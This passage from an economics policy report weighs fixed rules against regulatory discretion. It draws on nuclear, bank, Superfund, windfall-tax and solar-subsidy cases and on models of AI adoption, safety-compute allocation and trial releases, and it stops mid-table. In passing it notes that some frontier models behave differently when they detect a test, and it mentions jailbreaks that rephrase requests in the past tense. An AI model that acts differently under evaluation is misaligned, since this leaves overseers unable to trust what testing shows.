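An accident costing $5.25 billion would mean a premium of $50 million per reactor. The two layers of coverage together run out at about $15.5 billion. Operators could then owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor, according to a background paper by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses reactors. Congress would have to approve any further compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) notes that the law does not specify where that money would come from.

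An operator can look up these terms before it builds or buys a reactor. US *Senate Report 109-99* describes them as an exchange in which operators accept the insurance and the premium, and the law caps their liability in return. The ceiling rises with consumer prices at least once every five years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2003), for example, raised it by 14.2%, from $83.9 million to $95.8 million, because prices had risen by that much since the period used for the previous adjustment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2008) did not invite public comment on a later adjustment because it had no discretion and performed only "ministerial computations".

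The law also limits how fast the government can collect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2023) set the annual maximum at $24.7 million per reactor, so a full premium would take seven years to pay. The limit may delay compensation, but it spares reactor owners a sudden heavy bill, which should make officials less inclined to forgive the charge.

Companies have kept running reactors under these terms, but nobody knows how the premium would work in practice, because no American accident has been costly enough to trigger it. The premium probably does little to make operators careful. The operator responsible for an accident pays the same per reactor as all the others, so an extra $1 million of damage costs it only about $10,500 for each reactor it owns. Operators have much stronger reasons to avoid an accident, starting with the loss of the reactor itself. The premium mainly ensures that victims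 can collect compensation.

### A bank charge with the amount left open

The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) also had a legal duty to charge an industry for a disaster, but the law did not fix the amounts. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, and the government protected all their deposits, including those above the insured limit. Paul, Weiss' *FDIC Adopts Final Rule on Special Assessment Following March 2023 Bank Failures* explains that the law already required the FDIC to recover any loss from such a rescue through a special assessment. Banks could therefore foresee that somebody in the industry would pay, but not who or how much, because the FDIC decided both after the failures.

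The FDIC's *Special Assessment Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination* (2023) was designed to collect $16.3 billion over eight quarters by charging each bank 0.0336% per quarter of its uninsured deposits above the first $5 billion. A bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits would pay $33.6 million a quarter, or about $269 million over the full period. The FDIC estimated that 114 banking organisations would have to pay. In a memorandum on the rule, the FDIC (2023) argued that banks with large uninsured deposits had been the most vulnerable to a run and had benefited most from the rescue.

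The FDIC based the charge on deposits held on 31 December 2022, more than two months before the failures. Bankregblog's *FDIC Finalizes Special Assessment* reports that a few banks wanted a later date, arguing that it would better identify who had benefited and would not charge them for deposits they no longer held. The FDIC kept the December date, so banks could not reduce their bills by moving deposits. Davis Polk's *FDIC finalizes $16.3 billion special assessment* describes further provisions for banks that merged. FDIC staff had also proposed keeping the power to stop collecting early, extend the collection period or impose a final charge if the losses changed.

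A charge on past deposits can't reward any precaution, although it may affect how many uninsured deposits banks hold in future. The FDIC's charge was fairly easy to collect. The two banks that had caused the loss were gone, and the FDIC spread the bill over surviving banks, so it never had to decide whether to close a useful bank to collect the money.

### Superfund and waste already in the ground

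In 1978, chemicals seeped out of an old industrial dump at Love Canal in New York State, and President Carter ordered the evacuation of 900 residents. Congress responded in 1980 with the law usually called Superfund, which makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up, even after the sites have closed. Companies that had buried waste in the 1950s hadn't expected this liability, and it came too late to make them bury the waste more safely, so it could only raise money. Companies that produced waste after 1980 knew they might have to pay for a cleanup, though not how much it would cost.

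*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) reports an average cost of $43 million per pollution cleanup. The Love Canal cleanup took 21 years and cost $400 million. The government has claimed far more from some companies, including $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of its claims. When a polluter can't pay, a public trust fund pays for the cleanup. Taxes on companies that used hazardous substances originally financed this fund, and the US Treasury later took over.

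Akey and Appel studied whether companies take more care when they may have to pay for future cleanups. A parent company that puts a polluting plant into a subsidiary normally loses no more than the subsidiary is worth. But before 1998, some federal appeals courts made parents pay for cleanups if they controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Other courts did so only in cases of abuse, such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, so parents in about half of the sample became much less likely to have to pay.

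The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which here compares the change at plants under the broader tests, which the event affected, with the change at plants under the narrow test, which it should have affected little. The sample covers 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each, from 1994 to 2003. Akey and Appel compared plants that had the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals.

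In the five years after the ruling, ground pollution from the affected plants rose by about 5–9% relative to the others. The affected plants also became 15–17% less likely to make process improvements that cut pollution. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more production. The effect was concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries, where limited liability matters most.

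The groups were not perfectly matched. Affected plants had been doing more to reduce pollution before the ruling. The Supreme Court also confirmed that parents could be liable for plants they ran themselves, which the courts with the narrowest view of liability had barely recognised, so some of the gap could have come from greater care in the comparison group. The plants reported their own emissions, and nearly 85% of the records showed no emissions into the ground, so the result depended on a minority of plants. The estimated increase also changed from 10% in a draft, Akey and Appel (2018), to 5–9% in the *Journal of Finance* version, Akey and Appel (2021).

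Even so, this is fairly good evidence that companies take more care when somebody with money will have to pay later. The evidence concerns pollution that the plants could still prevent, so it supports liability that companies know about in advance. It gives no reason to expect that charging for waste already in the ground would bring any benefit beyond the revenue.

### Britain's two windfall taxes

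Britain has tried a windfall tax that it charged once, and another whose terms it kept changing. The first followed the sale of public utilities by Conservative governments. Many people thought the price had been too low, and Labour promised in opposition to tax the gains. It did so in July 1997, soon after winning power, as Oil & Gas Journal's *UK utilities hit by 'windfall' taxation plan* reported. Using the formula that Martin, in *Windfall Profit Taxes*, describes, a company owed

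0.23 × (9P − F)

where P was its average annual profit after tax over up to four years following the sale, and F was the price at which the government had sold it. A company that sold for £1 billion and then made £200 million a year would owe 23% of £800 million, or £184 million. If it had four full years of profits, this was the same as a tax of about 52% on all its profits over those years above 44% of the sale price.

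By 1997 both P and F were fixed by past events, so no company could change its bill. The original investors could not have known about the tax when they bought their shares. Labour had warned later investors that a tax was coming, but they didn't know the details. Before the election, The Independent's *Labour windfall begins to rot* described a £3 billion tax from which British Gas was likely to be exempt. The actual tax was meant to raise £5.2 billion, and according to The Independent's *Budget '97* (1997), British Gas, by then split into two companies, was the biggest loser, with a combined bill of £704 million.

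Chennells, in *The windfall tax*, thought that a one-off tax on past profits should be efficient if people believed the government would not repeat it. She also pointed out that the tax fell on the companies, although the gains had gone to whoever held their shares at the time. Firms that had since bought utilities used a similar argument to ask for an exemption. An exchange in Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1997) was about whether the Chancellor could still say that the tax would not affect the utilities' investment. By Chennells's reasoning, the effect on investment depended on what the utilities expected the government to do next.

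The second tax, the Energy Profits Levy, applies to oil and gas production. The government announced it in May 2022, with immediate effect, and then changed its main terms three times in less than two and a half years:

| Announced | Rate | Planned end |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 25% | December 2025 |
| November 2022 | 35% from January 2023 | March 2028 |
| March 2024 | 35% | March 2029 |
| October 2024 | 38% from November 2024 | March 2030 |

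CMS's *Increase and extension of Energy Profits Levy* (2022) records the first change. Tax Journal's *Spring Budget 2024 extension of energy profits levy* (2024) points out that the second came only months after the government had reaffirmed that the levy would end in March 2028. In the third, set out in the policy paper *Energy Profits Levy* (2024), the government also removed an investment allowance. Oil and gas companies already paid tax at 40%, so the levy now brings their total rate to 78%.

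The government did make one contingent promise to end the levy early. edie's *Government sets end-date for UK's oil and gas 'windfall tax'* reports that the tax rate would return to 40% if prices fell to $71.40 a barrel for oil and 54p a therm for gas. The Treasury did not expect prices to fall that far before the winter of 2027–28, so the promise cost it little at first.

How much a company loses from the levy depends largely on when it invested. Suppose it spent £100 before May 2022 and saved £40 by deducting this from its taxable profits. If all the returns arrive while the rate is 78%, it keeps only 22% of them and needs returns of about £273 to recover the remaining £60. Had the rate stayed at 40%, it would have needed only £100. New investors are in a much better position. In *Energy*, a parliamentary answer, the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2025) put tax relief on capital investment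 at £84.25 for every £100. To recover the other £15.75, a company needs returns of only about £72, ignoring interest.

On these figures, the levy takes a great deal from past investors but should not deter new ones unless they expect the rate to rise again before they earn their returns, which they might after three changes. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Keeps Oil and Gas Windfall Tax in Blow to Industry* (2025) reports the industry's complaint that the levy hurts investment and jobs. The complaint comes from the companies that pay the tax, and energy prices have moved so much since 2022 that the levy's effect would be hard to isolate.

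The policy has since become steadier. Wholesale gas prices rose by nearly 200% between February and October 2026, yet the government neither extended the levy nor ended it early, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Budget 2026* (2026). A permanent tax will replace the levy in April 2030, or sooner if prices fall below the thresholds. Deloitte's *Upstream oil and gas taxation* puts the new tax at 35% of revenue above set prices for oil and gas. The government plans to legislate for it in the 2026–27 Finance Bill, so companies should be able to calculate years ahead what they would owe at any given price.

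Electricity generators did less well. Ministers raised the rate of the separate Electricity Generator Levy from 1 July 2026 because generators were benefiting from high prices caused by the crisis in the Middle East (HM Treasury, *Electricity Generator Levy*, 2026). The levy exempts new investment, so it again protects future investors better than past ones.

### Spain's cancelled solar tariffs

Spain promised the owners of solar plants generous tariffs for their electricity, and so many people invested that the cost escalated. IISD's *A Cautionary Tale* calls the boom an investment bubble. In 2012 the government suspended support for new projects, and the European Commission warned that this would disturb investment (pv magazine, *EU criticizes Spain's renewable energy moratorium*, 2012). It later cut support for plants that were already running, in a package worth €2.7 billion (PV Tech,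 *Spain announces €2.7 billion cuts to clean energy support*). Cerdá and del Río (2016) examined the new scheme using real data from a very common type of solar plant. They found a substantial effect on the plant's cash flow and concluded that the scheme could be considered retroactive.

Spain's Supreme Court ruled that owners should "have foreseen" the changes, according to PV Tech's *Spain Supreme Court rules 2013/14 solar FiT cuts were not retroactive*. The solar producers' association replied that the ministry had not warned of retroactive cuts in the material it used to attract investors. An attentive owner could have noticed that the scheme was becoming expensive, but if owners had to allow for cuts whenever this happened, the guarantee was worth much less than it appeared.

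Foreign investors could also bring claims before international tribunals under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments. One tribunal ordered Spain to pay the American company NextEra €290.4 million, according to PV Tech's *Spain fights litigation over retroactive FiT cuts with more subsidies*, and dozens of other disputes were still open in 2019. PV Tech's *Subsidy u-turn could cost Spain €291m-plus in developer damages* reports that, in another case, a tribunal found Spain had breached the treaty in its treatment of Antin, an investor in two solar thermal projects in Granada.

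Investors reacted quickly. In The World's *Spanish government plan takes wind out of sails of country's renewable energy* (2013), the manager of a Danish energy fund said new investment in Spain was out of the question. *The impact of subsidy retraction on European renewable energy investments* (2021), a peer-reviewed study, examines support schemes across the EU from 2000 to 2017. It also uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing investment in countries that changed subsidies retroactively with investment elsewhere. It estimates that a retroactive change reduced the investment rate by about 45% for solar power and 16% for onshore wind.

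These figures may overstate how much lost trust reduced investment. The method assumes that, without the cuts, investment would have followed similar paths in both groups of countries. But a government is most likely to cut subsidies after a boom it can no longer afford, when investment might have fallen anyway. Spain had also stopped supporting new projects, so a new solar plant there would have earned less even if the government had honoured every old tariff. The larger effect on solar power could mean that solar investors relied more on the government's promise, or that the solar boom had been larger.

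Investment did recover. By 2019 Spanish solar companies were selling electricity to businesses and utilities under long-term contracts without any subsidy, so investors depended less on the government's promise. AI safety work has fewer alternative buyers, since most of the people it protects are not the developer's customers.

### Written formulas and surprise charges

The charges differ in what companies knew in advance and in whether they could still do anything about the bill:

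| Charge | Did companies know beforehand that they might have to pay? | Did they know how the bill would be worked out? | Could they still reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear premium | Yes | Yes | Only slightly |
| Bank assessment | Yes | No | No |
| Superfund, waste from before 1980 | No | No | Hardly |
| Superfund, later waste | Yes | In principle | Yes |
| 1997 windfall tax | Not when the utilities were sold | No | No |
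| Energy Profits Levy | Not before May 2022 | Yes, until the terms changed | Yes, for new investment |

Writing a formula beforehand is not enough to make companies careful. The nuclear premium has the most exact formula of the six, but an operator's own conduct barely affects its share. Under Superfund, nobody can know the cost of a cleanup decades ahead, yet the Bestfoods study suggests that companies respond to the prospect of paying it. A regulator that wants companies to be careful should therefore focus less on making the formula precise than on making each company's bill depend on the harm it causes.

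A surprise charge works without anyone having to believe a government promise. Britain's 1997 tax was designed to raise £5.2 billion from gains that companies could no longer undo. But surprise charges work less well each time, because investors learn to expect them. The Energy Profits Levy shows how a temporary charge becomes a permanent part of the tax system. Once that happens, a written schedule is clearly better than another surprise.

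### Promises to charge and promises to pay

The FDIC collected the charges it had promised to impose, while Spain cut subsidies it had promised to pay. One reason is that the costs fell on different people. The FDIC was recovering money for its own insurance fund from banks that could afford the bill. In Spain, every additional solar plant added to a cost borne by electricity customers and the state, and the package that cut the subsidies also raised customers' total bills by 3.2%. Britain has made a milder cut to its older renewable schemes by linking payments to a lower measure of inflation, which suggests that governments not in crisis are also tempted to cut promised subsidies.

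The Superfund bankruptcies show that a promise to charge can also fail when the government intends to collect but the companies do not have the money. None of these cases directly tests the problem of forgiven charges, because in none did officials have to choose between collecting a promised levy and keeping open a company the public depended on.

Broken promises to pay are also easier to notice than waived charges. When Spain cut its tariffs, the owners knew what they had lost, and foreign investors could demand compensation. When a regulator waives a levy, the loss is spread over people who may never learn of it and usually have no right to sue. There may well have been many more forgiven charges beyond the famous cases.

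### Fewer companies, faster change and larger harms

Frontier AI has far fewer companies than these industries. Split equally, the FDIC's $16.3 billion would have come to about $143 million for each of 114 banking organisations, but more than $3 billion for each of five AI developers. A shared charge would also do little to encourage care. In the running example, even if only two developers shared the charge equally, each would bear too little of the harm to justify the safety work. With five developers, work costing 10 would reduce a developer's expected share of the charge by only 3.2.

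The older charges also suit technologies that change slowly. Adjusting the nuclear ceiling for inflation every five years makes sense if a reactor stays about as dangerous throughout, but an AI developer may release several much more capable models in that time. Harm from an AI model would also often be harder to trace than the waste at Love Canal. That cleanup took 21 years, but the waste stayed where it was and investigators could trace it to the company that had dumped it.

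The two difference-in-differences studies measure ordinary business decisions, such as whether to modify a factory or build a solar plant. They offer some guidance for AI harms that a solvent company could pay for, but very little for a catastrophe. Even the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress wrote for disasters, provides only about $16 billion before Congress has to find more money, and any further compensation depends on Congress surviving the disaster.

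## How learning from deployment changes the case for fixed rules

A regulator can control a new technology most easily before anybody knows what it will do. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now usually called the Collingridge dilemma. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to give up language models once they have adopted them, even if students turn out to learn less with them.

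Time inconsistency is a reason for a regulator to bind itself early, because it will later be tempted to change its policy even if it has learned nothing new. But Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to stay flexible, because a regulator that binds itself early gives up the chance to use what it learns later.

How much a regulator gives up by committing to fixed rules depends on how it learns. A regulator that learns by waiting gets evidence over time, for instance from laboratory research, however little people use the technology. One that learns by deployment gets evidence from use, so it learns less if it allows less use. Two economic models of AI adoption reach nearly opposite conclusions because they differ on this point.

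### Slow adoption when time does the teaching

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster strikes, each sector already using the technology may be unable to switch back. A sector that cannot switch back suffers lasting damage, which grows as the technology becomes more capable.

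Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. Suppose that the initial probability is 20%, and that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 quiet years the probability has fallen to about 8%. A sector should switch once

αN − O > μλη · [O/(ρ − k) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g)]

N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, which grow at rates g and k, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. δ is the damage per unit of quality, and ρ is the discount rate. The left-hand side is the gain from using the new technology now, and the right-hand side is the risk of being trapped multiplied by what a trapped sector would lose.

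A technology that improves faster may call for slower adoption, because the last term becomes very large as the growth rate g approaches the discount rate ρ. With a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that grows at 2.6% a year is worth about 71 times its first year's value, while one that grows at 3.8% is worth 500 times. Delay also matters less for a fast-growing technology, because most of its benefits lie far in the future.

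Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with damage of one to five times a sector's output and a one-in-two chance of being trapped. Full adoption should then take about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. The same formula implies that the safest sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous sectors should wait longer. These long delays depend on damage exceeding the technology's output. When damage is smaller, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

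Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, and a tax on using the technology can correct this. Since learning depends only on time, a legislature already knows how confident it will be after each year without a disaster, so it could write the whole tax schedule today. Acemoglu and Lensman leave out taxes charged after a disaster, partly because these may not be credible. After a disaster, companies would already be abandoning the technology wherever they could, so the tax would not change what they did. A regulator that forgives a levy after the harm follows the same reasoning.

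### Faster adoption when use does the teaching

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents a two-period model in which evidence of harm comes from use of the technology. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, does damage d, which is larger than b. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible users who adopt it. A regulator that allows full adoption therefore learns for certain whether the technology is harmful, while one that allows none learns nothing.

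If adoption can be reversed, full adoption in the first period is worthwhile when

b − μd + q(1 − μ)b > 0

where μ is the probability that the technology is harmful and q is the discount factor. The first two terms are the expected result in the first period. The third is the value of continuing in the second period only if the technology has proved harmless.

Suppose b is 50 and d is 150, so that adoption is worth 50 if the technology is harmless and −100 if it is harmful. A regulator that could learn nothing would allow adoption only if the probability of harm was below 1/3. With q at 0.9, learning raises this limit to about 49%. The regulator may therefore allow a technology that it expects to do more harm than good at first, because it can stop adoption if the harm appears.

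Irreversible adoption makes the regulator more cautious if it started out optimistic. With the same numbers and a 25% probability of harm, it would allow about 78% of full adoption instead of all of it. At 35% it would still allow about 46%, although it would allow none if it could not learn. (These figures come from solving the model directly, because two formulas in the 2024 manuscript do not follow from its own equations.) Gans compares each case with a regulator that cannot learn, and uses the name "lab learning" for evidence that arrives without adoption:

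| | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by deployment | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The main disagreement is therefore whether a regulator can learn enough without deployment. Acemoglu and Lensman assume for simplicity that it can, and argue that people may recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. They also name learning from early adoption as a subject for future work. Gans thinks laboratory evidence works well when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as many physical products do. He expects it to work less well for products that change how people behave, such as a new social media algorithm.

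Frontier models seem closer to Gans's case, especially since some of them behave differently when they detect a test. But his assumption that evidence grows in proportion to use is probably too strong. The first million users are likely to reveal more than the next million, who will mostly do similar things. The evidence may also be of little use for the next model. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies' decisions to adopt AI, makes the related point that what a company learns from using one system may apply only to that system, so early deployment does not always teach it anything it can use later.

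Learning by deployment also makes a schedule based only on dates a poor rule, because how much a regulator learns depends on how widely the technology is used. In Gans's model, a regulator that initially puts the probability of harm at 20% and then sees no harm would lower its estimate to 18% after a release to a tenth of users, but to 11% after a release to half of them. A legislature that wanted charges or restrictions to follow the evidence would have to tie them to the amount of use and to what that use revealed.

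### What the freedom to revise is worth

Suppose that releasing a model is worth 50 to society if the model is benign and −100 if it is dangerous, and that the probability of danger is 1/5. If the regulator has promised to allow a full release whatever happens, the expected value is

(4/5) · 50 − (1/5) · 100 = 20

Now suppose that the regulator first allows a trial at a tenth of the full scale, which shows for certain whether the model is dangerous, and then releases only a benign model. A benign model is still worth 50 in total, while a dangerous one does 10 units of harm instead of 100:

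(4/5) · 50 − (1/5) · 10 = 38

The difference of 18 is the value of being free to revise. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) also favours deciding in two stages, with an experiment first where necessary and then a choice between release and withdrawal.

But a regulator that is free to stop a dangerous model is also free to make new demands of a benign one, once the developer has spent its money. If fear of such demands stops the project with probability f, the expected value to society is 38(1 − f). When f is above 18/38, or about 0.47, this is less than the 20 society could expect from a promise of full release, provided that developers believed the promise.

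The limit of 0.47 applies to how often projects stop, which may differ greatly from how often the regulator behaves badly. Suppose a developer must spend 20 beforehand and earns 40 if the regulator allows a full release. Four in five models pass the trial, so with an honest regulator the developer expects to earn 32. If it thinks there is a probability h that the regulator will take everything after a successful trial, it expects only 32(1 − h), and it drops the project when h is above 3/8. Every project with these costs would then stop, although cheaper ones might continue.

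Even a regulator that revises its rules honestly deters some developers. A developer that had to spend 35 would go ahead if the regulator promised full release, which would earn it 40, but not if it expected to earn only 32 after a trial. The state could solve this by paying slightly more than 3 towards the developer's costs before the trial.

The case for flexibility also depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous:

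| Probability of danger | Value of full release | Value of trial, then decision | Gain from revising | Chance of stopping the project that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 42.5 | 47 | 4.5 | 0.10 |
| 1/5 | 20 | 38 | 18 | 0.47 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 1 |

When a model is almost certainly safe, even slight fear among developers does more damage than a trial prevents, so the regulator has good reason to commit to fixed rules. At a probability of 1/3, full release is worth nothing on average, and the regulator should stay free to change the rules, however much this worries developers.

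These figures hold only if a small trial reveals everything. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) favours small-scale experiments over a pause, but in its formal model a trial at a tenth of the scale would detect a danger only a tenth of the time. That would reduce the gain from revising from 18 to 1.8. When adoption is reversible in that model, a small experiment is never the best choice, and the regulator should allow either full adoption or none.

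The regulator must also be able to stop the harm once the trial has revealed it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume, as does Gans, that irreversible damage is confined to those who have already adopted the technology. But if someone copied a model's weights (the numbers that define it) during a trial, the model could spread even after the regulator had withdrawn it. If a dangerous model had an even chance of spreading this way and doing the full 100 units of harm, the gain from a perfect trial would fall from 18 to 9.

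### Why a contingent rule may be impossible to write

It seems the regulator could avoid this problem by promising in advance to release the model if the trial shows that it is benign and to withdraw it otherwise. A developer that believed this contingent rule would have no reason to fear new demands, and society would get the full 38. Requate's pair of tax rates, one for successful research and one for failure, solves a similar problem in environmental policy.

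Two rates are enough in Requate's model because research can end in only two ways. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model and in Gans's, everyone also knows in advance what kind of damage to look for and has to learn only whether it will happen. A rule for a frontier model, however, would have to define a dangerous result before anyone had seen one.

A regulator could set rules in advance for known dangers, such as limits on how much help a model gives with biological weapons or on its ability to break into computers. The list might become long, since ten abilities that a model either has or lacks can combine in 1,024 ways, but a patient regulator could manage it. The regulator could not list an ability that nobody had thought of. For example, before researchers found that models would answer harmful requests rephrased in the past tense, a rule about such requests would probably not have mentioned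 verb tense.

The regulator could use broader words, such as "a serious danger to the public", to cover the unforeseen cases that a narrow rule would miss. Officials would then have to decide after the trial whether a result qualified, which would give them back the discretion that developers were afraid of.

Discretion would worry developers less if they could check afterwards how officials had used it. One test of whether an agency has broken a promise is whether it would have written the exception into its original announcement if somebody had thought of it. An opportunistic agency would claim that it would have. When the capability is new, developers have no earlier statement to check that claim against, and officials may have to keep some of the evidence secret, for instance if it describes a working method of attack.

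A simple calculation shows how much this can damage an honest regulator. Suppose that developers think there is a 3/4 chance that their regulator is honest and restricts only dangerous models, which are one in five. Otherwise, it is an opportunist that always finds a reason to restrict a model so that it can demand concessions. The chance of a restriction is then

(3/4) · (1/5) + (1/4) · 1 = 0.40

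The opportunist accounts for 0.25 of this 0.40 probability of a restriction. If developers cannot verify the reasons for a restriction, a single one should therefore raise their estimate that they face an opportunist from 25% to 62.5%. An honest regulator loses much of its reputation by imposing a justified restriction, and it may let the next dangerous model through to win trust back. Barro and Gordon's reputation mechanism avoids this problem because the public in their model can see whether the government has cheated.

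If developers could confirm that the model was dangerous, their estimate would stay at 25%, because opportunistic and honest regulators encounter dangerous models equally often. Better evidence would therefore help preserve the regulator's reputation even if nobody could write a better rule.

### Promising a risk ceiling and a deadline

Regulators may also have to make promises before they know how well safety research works. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studied this problem in two preprints from November 2026. Both calculate results for a calibrated scenario, so their figures follow from a set of judgments and are not estimates of the actual risk.

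*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator that makes two promises about a leading developer. One is that the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, will stay below a ceiling. The other is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have if development had gone at full speed, so that a rival cannot overtake the developer. The regulator does not know how productive safety research is, meaning how much a month of it lowers the risk from every later model.

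The scenario begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Gan takes its main figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the scenario lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that the compute available to the developer (chips and data centres) doubles every six months. The ceiling on risk is roughly 5% a month.

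Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as risky as the ceiling allows. Safety research would therefore have to halve the risk about 5.8 times. If the developer used all its compute for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity that Gan fits to the scenario, or 17.2 months altogether. Write a for the true productivity as a multiple of this fitted value. The two promises are compatible only if

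17.2/a ≤ 18 + 12

so a must be at least 0.57. If it is lower, no rule can keep both promises.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the developer also needs compute to build more capable models. Gan therefore proposes that the developer spend the first year only on safety research and then follow its original development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. The developer can keep both promises under this policy if a is at least 0.69.

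| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out | Can it promise both? | Lost value of customer services over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unresolved | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% |
| 1 (the fitted value) | Yes | 4.1%, with a shorter period of safety research |

At a productivity of 0.69, the policy lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers would receive no services for the first 30 months, but they would lose only 13% of the value over five years because compute grows so quickly that most of the value comes later.

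A regulator could promise both the ceiling and the deadline in good faith, then discover that productivity was only half the fitted value. It would have to break one promise, even though it had never been tempted to cheat. In one of Gan's simulations, keeping to the ceiling in this case would delay development by 25 months instead of 12. A developer could easily see the productivity finding as an excuse for stricter treatment.

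Gan's policy depends on early safety research continuing to protect later and more capable models. In a variant where half of the knowledge is lost as capability rises, the policy needs productivity above the fitted value. New capabilities could cause such a loss if old safeguards did not apply to them. The policy also works only if the regulator can measure the monthly risk and the developer obeys. Even then, the ceiling on monthly risk offers limited protection by itself, since a risk of about 5% a month could compound to 77% over 30 months.

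A regulator could also adjust the pace of development as it learned. Gan cites a result by Koh and Sanguanmoo, presumably from *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), that an adaptive limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers.

### Fixing how a developer divides its compute

The regulator could instead fix the shares of compute that go to safety research, capability research and customers. How productive safety research was would then affect the risk, but not when new capabilities arrive. In an extreme case from Gan's first preprint, safety research achieves nothing. A rule that gives it 25% of compute and cuts capability research to 7.7% then raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer operating models that are already dangerous.

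Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates how much a regulator loses by fixing the division of a developer's compute too early. At full speed, the developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. The regulator may take at most 11.5% of the services that customers would have received during the 18 months. If customers can use all the compute that becomes free when development ends, the best constant division raises the safety share to 14.8% and lowers the customers' share to 35.2%. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57.7%.

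Gan then supposes that the regulator must choose a constant division without knowing which of 13 safety technologies it faces. These differ, for example, in how productive safety research is and how well its results carry over to stronger models. The regulator considers only divisions that meet its budget and deadline in all 13 cases. For each division, it calculates how far the probability of catastrophe in each case would exceed what a fully informed regulator could achieve. It then chooses the division whose largest excess is smallest.

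In ten of the 13 cases, safety work does not also make models more capable. In these cases, not knowing the technology adds at most 0.28 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe under any of Gan's budgets. The regulator knows what each division will cost before it knows how well safety research works, and much the same divisions are best in all ten cases.

In the other three cases, safety work also speeds up capability research. Customers get better models sooner, so a regulator that knew this could devote more to safety. Not knowing it adds a loss of up to 5.90 points when customers can use the freed compute and the budget is 11.5%. The regulator could remove this whole loss by finding out whether safety work speeds up capability research, but finding out whether safety research is weak would not change it.

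A regulator that commits early may lose little by doing so and still face a very high risk. If the danger continues after development ends, the same rule leaves a 99.25% probability of catastrophe. Gan's informed regulator must also keep to constant shares, so the comparison does not measure the value of changing them over time. For a known technology, a schedule that moves more safety work to the early stages lowers the probability of catastrophe from 57.7% to 51.0%. The regulator could write this schedule in advance, and gains far more from the schedule than from knowing which of the ten technologies it faces.

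However, the regulator has a list of all 13 technologies before it commits. The results are therefore encouraging about uncertainty among known possibilities, but they do not cover capabilities that nobody has foreseen. A fixed division would also need better records than developers now keep. Gan reports that Anthropic estimated the share of its research compute that went to safety at about 6%, using best-effort labels for a single week. An auditor would have to check such labels continuously, and would find it hardest to classify safety work that also makes models more capable, which is where Gan's fixed rules lose the most.

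## Trial releases, approval and withdrawal

A trial release helps only if the developer runs it properly, the regulator learns the result, and somebody can still withdraw the model. Developers may not want to run one, because many believe their models are safer than the regulator thinks.

### Why charges fail when developers are optimistic

Guerreiro and colleagues model this disagreement. A developer has an AI system ready to sell. In the first period it chooses how many households to sell to, and in the second it can sell to all of them or withdraw the system. Each user gains from the system, but each use may also harm other people, and nobody knows how large the harm is. The developer expects less harm than the regulator does, and the regulator can't observe what the developer believes.

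Use in the first period may produce evidence, which everybody sees. With n users, the chance of this is

(n/k)^a

where k is the number of users that guarantees evidence and a is between 0 and 1. The first users therefore teach more than later ones, unlike in Gans's model.

Suppose that one period of full use brings users 50, all of which the developer can charge for, and does 150 of harm if the model is dangerous. The regulator puts the probability of danger at 1/2 and the developer puts it at 1/10. The two periods count equally, and a trial on a share x of users settles the question with probability √x. By the regulator's reckoning, the trial costs society 25x on average. If it shows that the model is benign, society gains 50 in the second period, and if it shows nothing, the regulator should withdraw the model. The expected gain is

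25√x − 25x

which is greatest when x is 1/4.

| Policy | Share of users in the first period | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −50 |
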